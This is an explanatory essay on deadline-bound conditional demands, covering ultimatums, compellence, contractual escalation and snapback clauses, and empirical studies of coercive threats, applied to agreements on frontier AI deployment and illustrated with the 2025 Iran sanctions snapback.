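# Conditional Demands with Deadlines in Agreements on Frontier AI Deployment

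## What is a conditional demand with a deadline?

A conditional demand with a deadline states what another party must do, by when, and what will follow if it does not. States have sent each other such demands since antiquity, and companies routinely put milder versions into their contracts. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have also received them. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) set a deadline for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

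A conditional demand with a deadline can come from outside any agreement, as an ultimatum does, or it can follow a sequence of steps that both sides accepted before any dispute began. The wording may be nearly identical, but the party receiving the demand has consented to the consequence only in the second case.

### The parts of a demand

Suppose a clinic buys its billing software from a supplier. The software starts charging patients twice, and the clinic writes to say it will end the contract unless the supplier repairs the fault within ten days. The demand is the repair. The trigger (the event or finding that starts the clock) is presumably the arrival of the letter, though the supplier might argue for the day its engineers first reproduced the fault. The deadline is ten days after the trigger, and the consequence of missing it is the end of the contract.

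Somebody also has to check whether the supplier complied. The clinic could run a day's invoices and look for duplicates, take the supplier's word for it, or ask an outsider. The supplier also needs to know that if the repair arrives on the ninth day, the contract is safe and the clinic won't produce a new complaint on the tenth. This is called assurance, a credible promise that the penalty will not follow if the other side meets the demand. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, thought that people who make threats tend to neglect assurance. They dwell on what they will do if the other side misbehaves and spend too little effort explaining what would satisfy them.

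Drawing on American crises from 1941 to 1991, George and Simons list three components of a full ultimatum in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*: a specific demand, a time limit and a threat of punishment. Tim Sweijs, research director at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), uses a narrower definition that counts only demands carrying a promise of violent punishment, according to HCSS's *Book Launch│The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*. That would exclude the clinic's letter and almost anything a company might send. A wider definition suits AI better: an ultimatum is any final conditional demand with a time limit and a threatened penalty. The clinic's letter qualifies if the clinic means its demand to be final.

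Even a deadline with a specific date can leave the timing of enforcement open. In November 1990 the UN Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. George and Simons report that the date at first marked only the point after which the coalition might attack at a time of its own choosing, and that it became a real deadline only as it approached.

### Threats, promises and contractual conditions

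The clinic's letter is a threat because the clinic proposes to leave the supplier worse off than it would otherwise be. A promise has the same if-then form but would leave the supplier better off, as in "repair the fault in ten days and we will renew for two years." Telling the two apart requires a view of what would otherwise have happened, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called the baseline, and people can disagree about the baseline in good faith. Suppose the contract expires in April anyway, and the clinic will renew only if the supplier fixes the fault. The supplier will take this as a threat if it had counted on renewal, but as an offer if it had expected to lose the clinic.

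The ambiguity matters because much commercial pressure consists of withholding things that nobody strictly owes. Leverage, the ability to impose a loss or withhold a benefit that the other side cares about, covers both readings. A demand can also combine threats with promises. George and Simons treat the offer of a "carrot" as one of the basic choices in designing a demand, and think it can sometimes achieve what the threatened punishment cannot alone.

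A contractual condition differs from a conditional demand. Section 224 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a standard summary of American contract law, defines a condition as an event that may or may not happen and on which a party's duty to perform depends (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach*). If the clinic has agreed to pay the annual fee once the software passes a test, and the software fails, the clinic does not yet owe the fee, and neither party has threatened the other. The supplier may not have broken a promise either, because, as Page explains in *Condition Distinguished From Covenant*, a true condition contains no promise by either party to make the event happen. The event can still end the parties' rights or replace them with others. If the supplier had also promised to pass the test by 1 May, failing would put it in breach as well as leave it unpaid.

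Continental European lawyers distinguish a condition, which depends on an uncertain future event, from a "time term", which depends on a certain one (Finkenauer 2012, *Condition and Time Term*). The clinic's demand combines a time term with a condition, because the thirteenth of March will certainly arrive but nobody knows whether the software will work by then. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether inside its developer, to a customer or to the public. The drafters of a deployment agreement could start a clock on a calendar date or when a model fails a safety test. Failing the test resembles Finkenauer's example of passing an exam, because it may happen at any time or never.

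### Deterrence and compellence

A threat can aim to keep someone from starting something, which is deterrence, or to make them act or stop acting, which Schelling called "compellence" because he could find no ordinary English word for it. The clinic is trying to deter if it writes "double-charge our patients again and we leave", and to compel if it writes "repair the software by the 13th or we leave".

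For Schelling, deterrence and compellence differ mostly in timing and initiative. Someone who makes a deterrent threat can wait forever, and hopes to. The other side sets the timing by crossing the line. Someone who wants to compel has to move first and set a deadline, since without one "tomorrow never comes". Schelling illustrates the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road leaves the oncoming driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants to clear a parked car out of the road has a harder job, because he must build up so much speed that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can prevent the crash.

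The deadline must be long enough for the other side to comply but short enough to give it a reason to. The timing of the punishment must also fit the demand. In Schelling's example, the United States could not usefully threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians were out by next month. A clinic makes the same mistake if it threatens to leave on day ten over a repair that takes three weeks.

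Compellent demands are also usually vaguer than deterrent ones. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far, and "cooperate" has no natural end. Similarly, a demand that a developer not release a given model is fairly easy to understand, while a demand that it make the model safe invites an argument about how safe. The assurance is also harder to give. Someone who complies with a deterrent threat can see each day that good behaviour brings no punishment. Someone who yields to a compellent threat has to trust that a second demand won't follow, and Schelling saw little that could establish this in advance apart from a long record of keeping one's word.

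Alexander George, the political scientist who wrote the theoretical chapters of George and Simons, disliked the word "compellence" because he thought it blurred the line between defensive and offensive threats and implied too much reliance on threats generally. He preferred "coercive diplomacy", which he limited to persuading an opponent to stop or reverse something already under way. He used "blackmail" for threats that aim to extract something of value from a victim. Defensive demands are harder to achieve the more ambitious they are, and George ranked them from least to most ambitious: that the opponent stop short of its goal, that it undo what it has done, and, at the outer limit, that it change its government.

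George's distinction works best when everyone agrees on what the status quo was. If a customer and a developer disagree about which uses of a model their licence allowed, each will describe its own demand as defensive. Schelling's more neutral word is therefore probably safer for disputes over AI.

### George's four variants

Some attempts to compel lack parts of an ultimatum. George sorted attempts to compel into four variants by how much urgency and how large a threat the coercing side conveys. The examples come from cases in George and Simons.

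| Variant | What the coercing side does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | States a demand, a time limit and a severe punishment | The UN Security Council gives Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait or face war |
| Tacit ultimatum | Conveys urgency and a severe threat without setting an explicit time limit | In July 1941 the United States cuts off the oil that Japan's military needs, while demanding that Japan leave China |
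| Gradual turning of the screw | Warns at the outset that pressure will rise by steps, then raises it, with no urgent time limit | Before its ultimatum, the Security Council imposes increasingly severe economic sanctions on Iraq |
| Try-and-see | Makes a demand with one limited threat or action, then waits before deciding on another | In February 1993 the Clinton administration presses the Bosnian combatants to accept a peace plan, hinting at air power and calling for tougher sanctions |

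The clinic could use any of these. It could complain, withhold payment on one invoice and see what happens (try-and-see). It could announce that it will withhold a little more each week until the software works. It could stop paying altogether and start moving its records to a competitor without naming a date, leaving the supplier to draw its own conclusion. Or it could send the ten-day letter.

In practice the categories overlap. Governments shift from one to another, sometimes without intending to, and the Iraq case passed through two in a few months. George also warned against judging the odds of success by the form alone.

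### Imposed from outside, or accepted in advance

Now suppose the clinic and the supplier had agreed on how to handle faults when they first signed. Under their contract, a written fault report from the clinic is the trigger. The supplier then has ten days to repair the software. This is a cure period, the time a party in breach has to fix the breach before the other party may act on it. If the ten days pass without a repair, the clinic may withhold a fifth of the monthly fee, and after thirty days it may announce that it is leaving. A term that sets out increasingly heavy measures for continued non-compliance is an escalation clause. After the announcement, the clinic must wait two weeks before leaving, and those two weeks are the notice period.

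The parties could also agree on a relaxation condition, which loosens the agreement's limits once it is met. For example, after six months without a serious fault, the supplier may install updates without asking the clinic first. Another option is a snapback, which restores suspended penalties unless someone decides to keep them suspended. Suppose the clinic suspends the fee reduction after a good repair, and the fault recurs. With a snapback, the reduction returns unless the supplier wins a decision to prevent it, whereas without one the clinic would have to win a decision to restore it.

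The supplier may face much the same commercial loss under this contract as under the angry letter, but here it accepted the risk when it signed, and it could have asked for twenty days or a higher fee in return. When the letter comes without warning, the clinic is claiming a power that the supplier may well deny it has. If their contract gave the clinic no right to leave over this kind of fault, carrying out the threat could put the clinic in breach.

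An ultimatum depends on the other side expecting the punishment, even if the sender does not intend to carry it out. The bluff is one of the four types of ultimatum in Sweijs's classification, as HCSS lists them. An escalation clause depends less on belief, because the clinic already holds the right to act. The supplier may still doubt that the clinic will use that right, since a clinic that cannot run without the software may never dare to leave. If the clinic keeps accepting late repairs without protest, it may even lose the right to object through waiver, the loss of a contractual right through words or conduct.

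Agreeing in advance helps most with the terms that a hurried demand leaves out. The parties can settle who runs the test and what counts as passing before either knows which answer will suit it. They can also write down the demand's limits, which gives the supplier some protection against the second demand that worried Schelling that doesn't depend entirely on the clinic's reputation.

The boundary is not always clear. A law with dated obligations gives companies plenty of warning but binds them whether or not they agree, so it shares features with both. Some agreed sequences also begin as threats. During the Laos crisis of 1961–62, the Kennedy administration combined veiled military threats with an offer to withdraw the US military mission and send all aid through an international body if the Communist governments reciprocated. George and Simons list precise settlement terms like these,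 with procedures for implementing and verifying them, among the conditions that favour coercive diplomacy.

A workable test is the source of the power to impose the consequence. If that power comes from terms both sides accepted before the dispute, the sequence is agreed. Otherwise, the demand is imposed, even if the parties already have a contract with each other.

### Who can withhold what in frontier AI

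Government customers can withhold money and access to classified or specialised work, which a developer may want for reasons besides the money. The US government can also issue a supply chain risk designation, which bars a supplier's products from covered government contracts. A developer facing this designation could lose more than the contract in dispute.

Depending on the law they enforce, regulators may be able to keep a model off the market, order its withdrawal or fine its developer. Because their demands rest on statute, regulators don't need the developer's consent, but they can demand only what the statute allows.

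Developers often receive these demands, but they also have the leverage to make them. A developer can suspend a customer's access to a model, or withhold updates and technical support, until the customer stops a use that the licence forbids. This leverage is weaker when the customer can easily switch to a competitor. Developers themselves depend on suppliers of chips and cloud computing, who can hold back deliveries or capacity. Schelling describes a military precedent for withholding supplies in this way. In June 1945 French forces had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and they announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. Rather than try to dislodge them, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army, which depended completely on American supplies, would get no more until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley, and the French withdrew.

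Rival states can refuse each other chips, chipmaking equipment and access to their markets. A state that has agreed to delay some deployment can also threaten to go ahead if the other side does. No court can enforce their agreement, so each state has to rely mostly on the threat of these measures to make the other comply.

One actor may hold several of these positions at once, as governments regularly do. The same state can be a developer's customer, its regulator and the authority that licenses exports of the chips the developer needs. When such a state objects to something under a procurement contract, it can use the contract's remedies, which the developer accepted, or its sovereign powers, which the developer never agreed to put at stake in that deal. By the test above, a demand backed by sovereign powers is imposed, even if it concerns the meaning of a clause that both sides signed.

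## When do deadlines backed by threats work?

A threat with a deadline works when the target expects refusing to leave it worse off than complying. That depends on how likely punishment is after a refusal and how sure the target is that complying will prevent it. Over the past century, states that threatened each other with force got compliance in a little under half of the recorded cases. That figure is a poor guide to the odds of any single threat, partly because the most effective threats may never enter the records, and an even worse guide to threats against companies.

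### Deadlines, punishments and assurances

A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to the offence, because nobody has to carry it out if it works. Schelling points out that compelling someone often requires starting the punishment and keeping it up until they act. The threatener therefore needs a punishment that it can itself bear for as long as that takes. If a clinic stops paying its billing supplier and the supplier responds by switching off the software, the clinic may run out of patience first.

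Without a deadline, the threatener never reaches a moment when it must either act or admit that it won't. Schelling compares such a threat to Zeno's tortoise, which takes forever to reach a border because it keeps crossing smaller and smaller parts of the remaining distance. Some kinds of pressure work without a deadline. In Schelling's example, a landlord turns off the water and electricity instead of evicting the tenant, and the discomfort builds until the tenant leaves. This is close to George's gradual turning of the screw, and it suits a threatener who can wait.

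A demand with a deadline can still be evaded if nobody has defined compliance. Schelling describes a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades, until the parents are calling out not to swim too far. In 2017, Madrid set Catalonia's regional government several deadlines during the region's drive for independence, and each time the Catalans managed to stall or create ambiguity, according to a newspaper article that HCSS republished. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy*, which combines statistics with case studies, finds that American demands were less likely to succeed when they were not specific. One explanation it offers is that a target can misread a vague demand and defy it by accident.

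The threatener must also be able to stop or reverse the punishment, or the target gains nothing by complying. This is harder when compliance takes months, as it would if the clinic demanded six months without billing errors. Schelling thought that the threatener then needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the punishment. The clinic might ask for a deposit and return it after the six months.

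Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the target must also believe the pain depends on its own behaviour. Libraries that want overdue books back forgive the fines, because a borrower who expects a fine either way may as well keep the book. Schelling admits that he relied on the vague threat of his own anger to control his children. When one of them pointed out that "Daddy's mad already," the threat stopped working.

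### A model of the target's choice

A small model shows how much the assurance matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of anything.

Suppose that repairing the software would cost the supplier an amount C, and that losing the clinic's business would cost it L. Let q be the probability that the clinic leaves if the supplier refuses to make the repair, and s the probability that the clinic leaves even though the supplier has complied. A supplier that refuses expects to lose qL. A supplier that complies loses C for certain and still expects to lose sL. It therefore complies only if

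C + sL < qL, which is the same as C < (q − s)L.

Suppose C is 40, L is 100 and q is 0.6. If s is 0.1, the right-hand side is 50, which is more than C, so the supplier makes the repair. If s is 0.3, the right-hand side falls to 30 and the supplier refuses, even though the repair costs the same and the clinic is just as likely to punish a refusal. The supplier's decision changes when s passes 0.2, where the right-hand side equals C.

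A clinic whose letter has failed will probably try to look more determined. If it could raise q from 0.6 to 0.8 and leave s at 0.3, the supplier would give in. But the obvious way to look determined is to start negotiating with a competitor, and the supplier may conclude that the clinic is leaving whatever happens. If s also rises to 0.5, the gap between them is still 0.3 and the supplier still refuses. A larger punishment helps only if q is greater than s, and the clinic may be less willing to carry it out, in which case q falls.

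Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power in international politics makes threats more credible and promises of restraint less credible. The American threat against Iraq in 2003 may be an example. Sechser (2011) notes in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* that some scholars think the Bush administration planned to invade however Iraq replied. If Iraq's leaders thought so too, they had little reason to comply, because q and s were almost equal.

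The model leaves out a good deal. Yielding may invite a second demand, which could hurt the target more than the punishment it avoided, and a proud target may count humiliation as part of C. People also don't calculate this neatly. *Deadlines as Behavior in Diplomacy and International Law* (2021) draws on research in other fields which found that people set and respond to deadlines with "bounded" rationality, meaning that their attention and judgement are limited. A target may miss a deadline it would have been better off meeting, and a threatener may pick a date that leaves too little time.

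### Audience costs

The clinic can't set q just by announcing it. Once the deadline has passed, the clinic has to compare what it would lose by leaving with what it would lose by staying after it said it would leave. Suppose it would lose 30 by moving to a competitor and 20 by backing down, because the supplier would then take its next complaint less seriously. The clinic will back down. A supplier that knows both numbers will put q at zero and ignore the letter, however large L is. In practice the supplier has to guess, so q usually lies between zero and one.

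Now suppose the clinic's director has told the whole staff that the supplier has ten days. Backing down would embarrass the director, which raises its total cost to 35, so the clinic will leave. The political scientist James Fearon built a theory of international crises on this effect in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). An audience cost is the political damage that leaders suffer at home if they escalate a crisis and then back down. This damage makes retreat less attractive, so an opponent who can see it has more reason to believe the threat. Fearon argued that democratic leaders face higher audience costs than autocrats and can therefore signal their intentions more convincingly.

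Fearon later distinguished this way of "tying hands", which hurts the leader only if he backs down, from "sinking costs", such as paying to mobilise troops whether or not a war follows. Both can show resolve, but only tying hands changes what the leader will want to do when the deadline arrives.

Publicity can also make the target less willing to comply, because giving in publicly is more humiliating than giving in privately. Suppose that, in the model, going public raises q from 0.6 to 0.7 but raises the supplier's cost of complying from 40 to 65. With s at 0.1, the supplier compares 65 with 60 and refuses, though it would have yielded to a private letter. Whether audience costs help a threatener on balance is therefore an empirical question.

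### Does a record of standing firm help?

A threatener that backs down may also be less credible in later disputes with other parties. Schelling thought that abandoning one commitment discredits the others. He quotes the Volciani, a people in Spain whom Rome asked for an alliance after failing to defend its ally Saguntum against Hannibal. They advised Rome to look for friends somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum.

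Several political scientists doubt that reputations for resolve work like this. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests and pay little attention to its past behaviour. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people tend to explain behaviour they welcome by circumstances and behaviour they dislike by character. An adversary pleased to see a state back down will therefore attribute the retreat to circumstances rather than to weakness. If Press and Mercer are right, a government gains little by harming itself to carry out a threat merely to protect its reputation.

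In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that reputation matters, citing statistical evidence that states which had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges. This conflicts with Press less than it seems to, because Press studied how leaders reason once a crisis has begun, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied whether disputes begin at all. Reputation could have most of its effect before a crisis, by influencing which states challenge which others, and rarely come up in what leaders say during one.

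A target wants to know about a threatener's restraint as well as its resolve. Cebul and colleagues point to a reputation for restraint, which affects s just as a reputation for resolve affects q. A threatener that has punished every refusal, but has also made new demands after every concession, may gain little from its record.

### What the case studies and datasets found

Researchers have measured success in different ways. *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, collects case studies of American attempts at coercive diplomacy, mostly after the Cold War. It counts an attempt as a success if the target changed course under threats or limited force, and as a failure if that took a full-scale war. Scholars usually cite it for a success rate of about a third, but it covers fewer than two dozen cases, so reclassifying one or two would change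 the rate noticeably. The conditions that Art lists as helpful include clear demands, a sense of urgency, a coercer more motivated than the target, and a target that fears escalation.

To get enough cases for statistics, Sechser collected 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it did not. He left out threats made during wars, implied demands, and threats against rebels, terrorist groups and other non-state actors. A threat counted as a success if the target voluntarily complied with the main substance of the demand. Partial compliance did not count, and neither did getting the same result by force, so the coalition's 1990 threat to Iraq over Kuwait was a failure even though the coalition later drove the Iraqis out. By this standard, 87 of the 210 threats (41.4 percent) succeeded.

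| Threats in Sechser's dataset | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener mobilised or made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Threatener spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatener spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Threatener alone had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatener was a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
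| Threatener was not a democracy | 145 | 42.1% |

Democracies did no better than other states, which fits poorly with Fearon's argument. Threats accompanied by shows of force succeeded far more often, so sinking costs may persuade better than tying hands. Sechser's comparisons have no controls, however, and the second result could have other explanations. Troops near a border change the military balance as well as sending a signal, and states may mobilise mainly over the disputes they care about most. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford dissertation, uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every compellent mobilisation and verbal presidential threat by the United States since 1970. Its results call into question theories about both kinds of signal, as well as about reputation and assurances. These results are a reason not to rely too heavily on the model above, at least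 for American military threats.

More puzzlingly, stronger states did worse. Sechser suggests elsewhere that a target facing a powerful threatener has more reason to stand firm, because it worries about its reputation in later disputes with the same opponent. In the model's terms, the target loses more by yielding.

Neither study isolates the effect of a deadline. Sechser did not require one, and found that compellent threats rarely include an explicit deadline because leaders like to keep their options open. He thinks researchers should test whether deadlines help. All 87 ultimata in Sweijs's *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy* (2023), issued between 1920 and 2020, have a deadline. Sweijs argues, against the usual view, that ultimata are not especially risky for the states that issue them. HCSS, his institute, reports compliance in "almost half" of the cases, and says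 that when cases escalated, the coercers still got what they demanded in most of them.

The difference between "almost half" and 41.4 percent doesn't establish that deadlines help. The two researchers used different rules for choosing cases, and a government that commits itself to a date has probably already decided that it is ready to act. The deadline may reflect that resolve and add little of its own.

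Success rates can be much higher if they include cases where the issuer got its way by force. In a 2017 interview that HCSS republished, Sweijs described an earlier version of his dataset with 86 cases. He said that the weaker party refused in half of them, and that the issuer then used coercive measures or force and eventually got its way in nine cases out of ten. The nine in ten could refer to all the cases or only to the refusals. Either way, the extra successes came from carrying out the punishment, which a threatener normally hopes to avoid. As a counterexample, Sweijs cited the Netherlands, which issued several ultimata during Indonesia's struggle for independence in the 1940s and followed them with military escalation, but lost the colony because the Indonesians had won international support.

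Success rates for narrower sets of cases depend just as much on definitions. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) find a 30 percent success rate for nuclear compellence, while Sechser finds 18.2 percent for states with a nuclear advantage. But Sechser's category covers any military threat by a nuclear state against a non-nuclear one, and he thinks only one of its six successes plausibly involved the possible use of nuclear weapons.

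### The threats that nobody counts

All these rates cover only threats that were made and recorded. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, one side has leverage over the other. In 50 of them, the weaker side expects a threat and gives way before it is made. In 20, the stronger side expects a threat to fail and doesn't make one. In the remaining 30, it makes a threat, and 12 of those threats work. A researcher would report a success rate of 40 percent, although the stronger side's leverage worked in 62 of the 100 disputes.

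This kind of selection could explain part of the puzzle about power. If timid opponents of a strong state concede early, the opponents it ends up threatening are unusually stubborn or unusually attached to whatever is at stake. A weak state gets fewer early concessions and may make threats only when it has good reason to expect success, so its threats could succeed more often even though they frighten people less. Sechser notes that Fearon found a similar effect in deterrence. Signs that a defender cares about a protégé, such as an alliance, keep less determined challengers away, so deterrence can fail more often in the crises that still occur.

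Record-keeping distorts the rates too. Two of the conflict datasets Sechser used include only disputes that led to military action or raised the risk of war, so they may miss threats that the target obeyed immediately or ignored. He added material from many other histories, but more than 90 percent of his cases appear in news reports of the time, and a threat that worked in private is less likely to have made the news. An earlier dataset made the opposite error by counting every war as a failed compellent threat, even surprise attacks made without a prior demand.

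### From armies to companies and regulators

None of these datasets covers a regulator or customer giving a company a few days or weeks to fix a product. Sechser excluded non-state targets, and more than half of his episodes involved demands for territory. Sweijs included a few secessions and a war of decolonisation, which are closer to a government dealing with someone under its own authority, but the punishment was still violent. So neither 41 percent nor a half is a reliable estimate of the chance that a software company will meet a deadline.

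Explanations for why threats work apply to commercial disputes better than the success rates do. Economic sanctions lie between military and commercial pressure, and *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* (2020) tests three explanations for why threatening them works: the harm the sanctions would do to the target, the target's uncertainty about the sender's resolve, and the domestic backlash the sender would face for an empty threat. All three have counterparts in a dispute between a company and its customer. The advice to make demands specific should also apply, since a company can misread a vague demand as easily as a state can.

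Courts make the biggest difference. A company that thinks a threatened penalty is unlawful can ask a judge to block it, and if it expects to win, q is low no matter how determined the threatener is. Courts can also strengthen assurances, because a company can enforce a customer's contractual promise not to terminate after a timely repair, or a regulator's signed settlement closing an investigation. Enforceable assurances like these lower s, and the governments Schelling wrote about mostly lacked them.

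Reputation may matter more here than between states. A regulator deals with hundreds of firms under the same rules, and the firms' lawyers tell each other which deadlines it enforces. The cases are similar enough that its past conduct helps firms predict what it will do, whereas a government's behaviour in one military crisis may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the next. Audience costs also fall more easily on the party being threatened. A developer that has publicly promised its staff and customers never to allow a certain use of its models loses standing with them if it gives in, much as a president loses standing with voters for withdrawing a threat. The promise makes the developer's refusal more credible, but it also makes the dispute harder to settle.

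Finally, power may create the same difficulty for a government facing a developer as for a strong state facing a weak one. A government that is a customer, a regulator and a licensing authority can impose a very large L. But if the developer complies with a demand the government makes in one role, the government can make a new demand in another, and the developer knows this. Adding penalties does not reduce that worry. The government would do better to state in writing which powers it will not use if the developer complies, and to have someone with authority over all of those powers sign the promise.

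## How do treaties and UN resolutions write deadlines and escalation into their text?

Parties that agree on a deadline also need to agree on what happens if they can't settle whether anyone missed it. When the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in 2015, it provided that they would return unless it voted to keep them lifted. They returned on schedule in 2025. The Council's 2002 resolution on Iraq had no such rule. When the United States and Britain invaded, members were still arguing over whether the Council had to make another decision. But a clear rule doesn't guarantee compliance. More than a year after the sanctions on Iran returned, Iran still denies inspectors the access they want, and Iran, Russia and China say the sanctions are not in force.

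### How the Iran snapback works

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions that the UN Security Council had imposed between 2006 and 2010. The Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), which passed unanimously, endorsed this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA).

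Under the Council's ordinary rules, restoring the sanctions would have needed nine of its fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), so Russia or China could have protected Iran with a veto. The negotiators avoided this by changing the question the Council votes on. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes a two-stage process, first among the participants in the agreement and then in the Council.

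| Step | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint of "significant non-performance" | Any participant, to a Joint Commission of all the participants | 15 days, longer if all agree |
| Review | Foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both | 15 days |
| Last attempt to settle, if the board has given an opinion | The Joint Commission | 5 days |
| Notification to the Security Council | The complaining state | Starts a 30-day clock |
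| Draft resolution to continue the relief | Any Council member, or the Council's president if no member has submitted one after ten days | Vote due before the 30 days end |
| Return of the sanctions | Nobody | Midnight GMT after the thirtieth day, unless the draft has passed |

If France complains and Russia wants to protect Iran, Russia needs the Council to pass a resolution continuing sanctions relief, which France can veto. Russia cannot use its own veto to protect Iran because there is no proposal to restore sanctions for it to block. France can therefore restore sanctions without the support of any other member. Germany has no veto, so a complaint from Germany alone could succeed only if a permanent member voted against continued relief or at least seven of the fifteen members withheld their support.

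The thirty days are both a notice period and a cure period. Under paragraph 13 of the resolution, the sanctions relief continues if the complaining state tells the Council within that time that the parties have resolved the issue. Unless the Council adopts a new resolution, Iran can keep the relief only by satisfying the complaining state.

All the old UN sanctions return together, whether the complaint concerns a small excess of heavy water or a large stock of enriched uranium, although paragraph 14 exempts contracts signed before they return. A participant that wanted a milder response could suspend some of its own commitments instead. Iran also stated in the JCPOA that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop observing the limits, so using the snapback was likely to end the deal.

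### Britain, France and Germany use it

The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In August 2020, the United States tried to start the snapback anyway. Most other Council members dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant, according to Security Council Report.

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, were still participants, but their right was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025. Because the process took thirty days, they had to notify the Council by about mid-September to finish in time. They also had a reason to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council's presidency.

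The E3 first warned Iran, in the UK government's *Iran nuclear E3 letter 8 August 2025* (2025), that they were ready to start the snapback if it had neither reached a diplomatic solution by the end of August nor taken up their offer to extend the resolution. To get the extension, Iran would have to restore access for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), account for its highly enriched uranium and resume talks with the United States. Iran already owed the IAEA cooperation under other agreements, but the JCPOA did not oblige it to negotiate a new deal with Washington. The E3 were thus using a penalty procedure that Iran had accepted in 2015 to press for talks that it had not agreed to hold.

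On 28 August 2025, Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward sent the Council a notification from their three foreign ministers (*Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*). It cites IAEA figures from May showing that Iran had stockpiled 8,413 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than forty times the agreed limit. Of this, 409 kilograms was enriched up to 60 percent, while the agreed limit was 3.67 percent and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June, so nobody outside Iran could verify where this material was.

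On 19 September, four Council members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

A week later Russia and China proposed extending the whole arrangement by six months, but their draft failed by the same margin. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* summarises the debate, which centred on whether Iran had done what the E3 asked. Russia pointed to an agreement on inspections that Iran and the IAEA had signed in Cairo on 9 September, and to Iran's readiness to talk to Washington. France replied that Iran had not resumed cooperation or revealed where the highly enriched uranium was,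 and had offered "intermediate options" in place of talks. Sierra Leone welcomed the Cairo agreement but voted against the extension because the draft contained no concrete steps with dates. The E3 had never said publicly how much progress Iran had to make by what date, and the resolution left that judgement to them. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

### The objections

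Russia's Foreign Ministry rejected the notification in a statement forwarded to the Council in *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (Polyanskiy, 2025). It argued, among other things, that the Europeans had lost the right to use the JCPOA's penalties because they had broken the agreement themselves, by going along with American sanctions and by keeping their own sanctions beyond October 2023, when the JCPOA called for those to end. Iran takes the same position. The E3 answer that they kept their commitments throughout, and that Iran stopped keeping its own in 2019.

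Russia also argues that the E3 skipped the first stage. It says the Joint Commission never met to consider their complaint and the dispute process never began. The E3 say they referred the dispute to the commission on 14 January 2020, that the JCPOA's coordinator acknowledged the referral the same day, and that the participants then agreed to allow more time. Security Council Report says the E3 started the process and later suspended it.

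The wording of the resolution favours the E3. As Britain told the Council, paragraph 11 requires only that a participant notify the Council of an issue it believes constitutes significant non-performance. But under the JCPOA, that step comes after the dispute stage. Neither document names anyone who can rule on whether that stage has finished, and no court has ruled on that question.

The parties disagree about whether Resolution 2231 still exists. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025), the E3 argue that the snapback cancelled the paragraph that would have ended the resolution on 18 October. Russia, China and Iran maintain that there was no snapback, so the resolution ended on that date and the sanctions are permanently lifted. Each conclusion follows from its premise, so the dispute about the end date depends entirely on the original dispute about the notification.

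### What happened after the sanctions returned

The UN Secretariat sided with the E3 in practice by notifying all member states and putting the old sanctions lists back online. Running the sanctions was harder, because it required decisions that the snapback clause did not make automatic. The restored resolutions provide for a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report on violations, and Council members must accept the people who serve on both.

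By September 2026 the committee still had no chair and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). China and Russia had rejected eight candidates for the panel. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that eleven members supported. By then the dispute had also held up the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

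So the veto regained its usual effect as soon as a new decision was needed. Britain maintains that the sanctions themselves still bind every state. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions one possible substitute for the panel: a monitoring team run by France, Germany, Britain and the United States, similar to the arrangement that followed Russia's veto of the North Korea panel in 2024.

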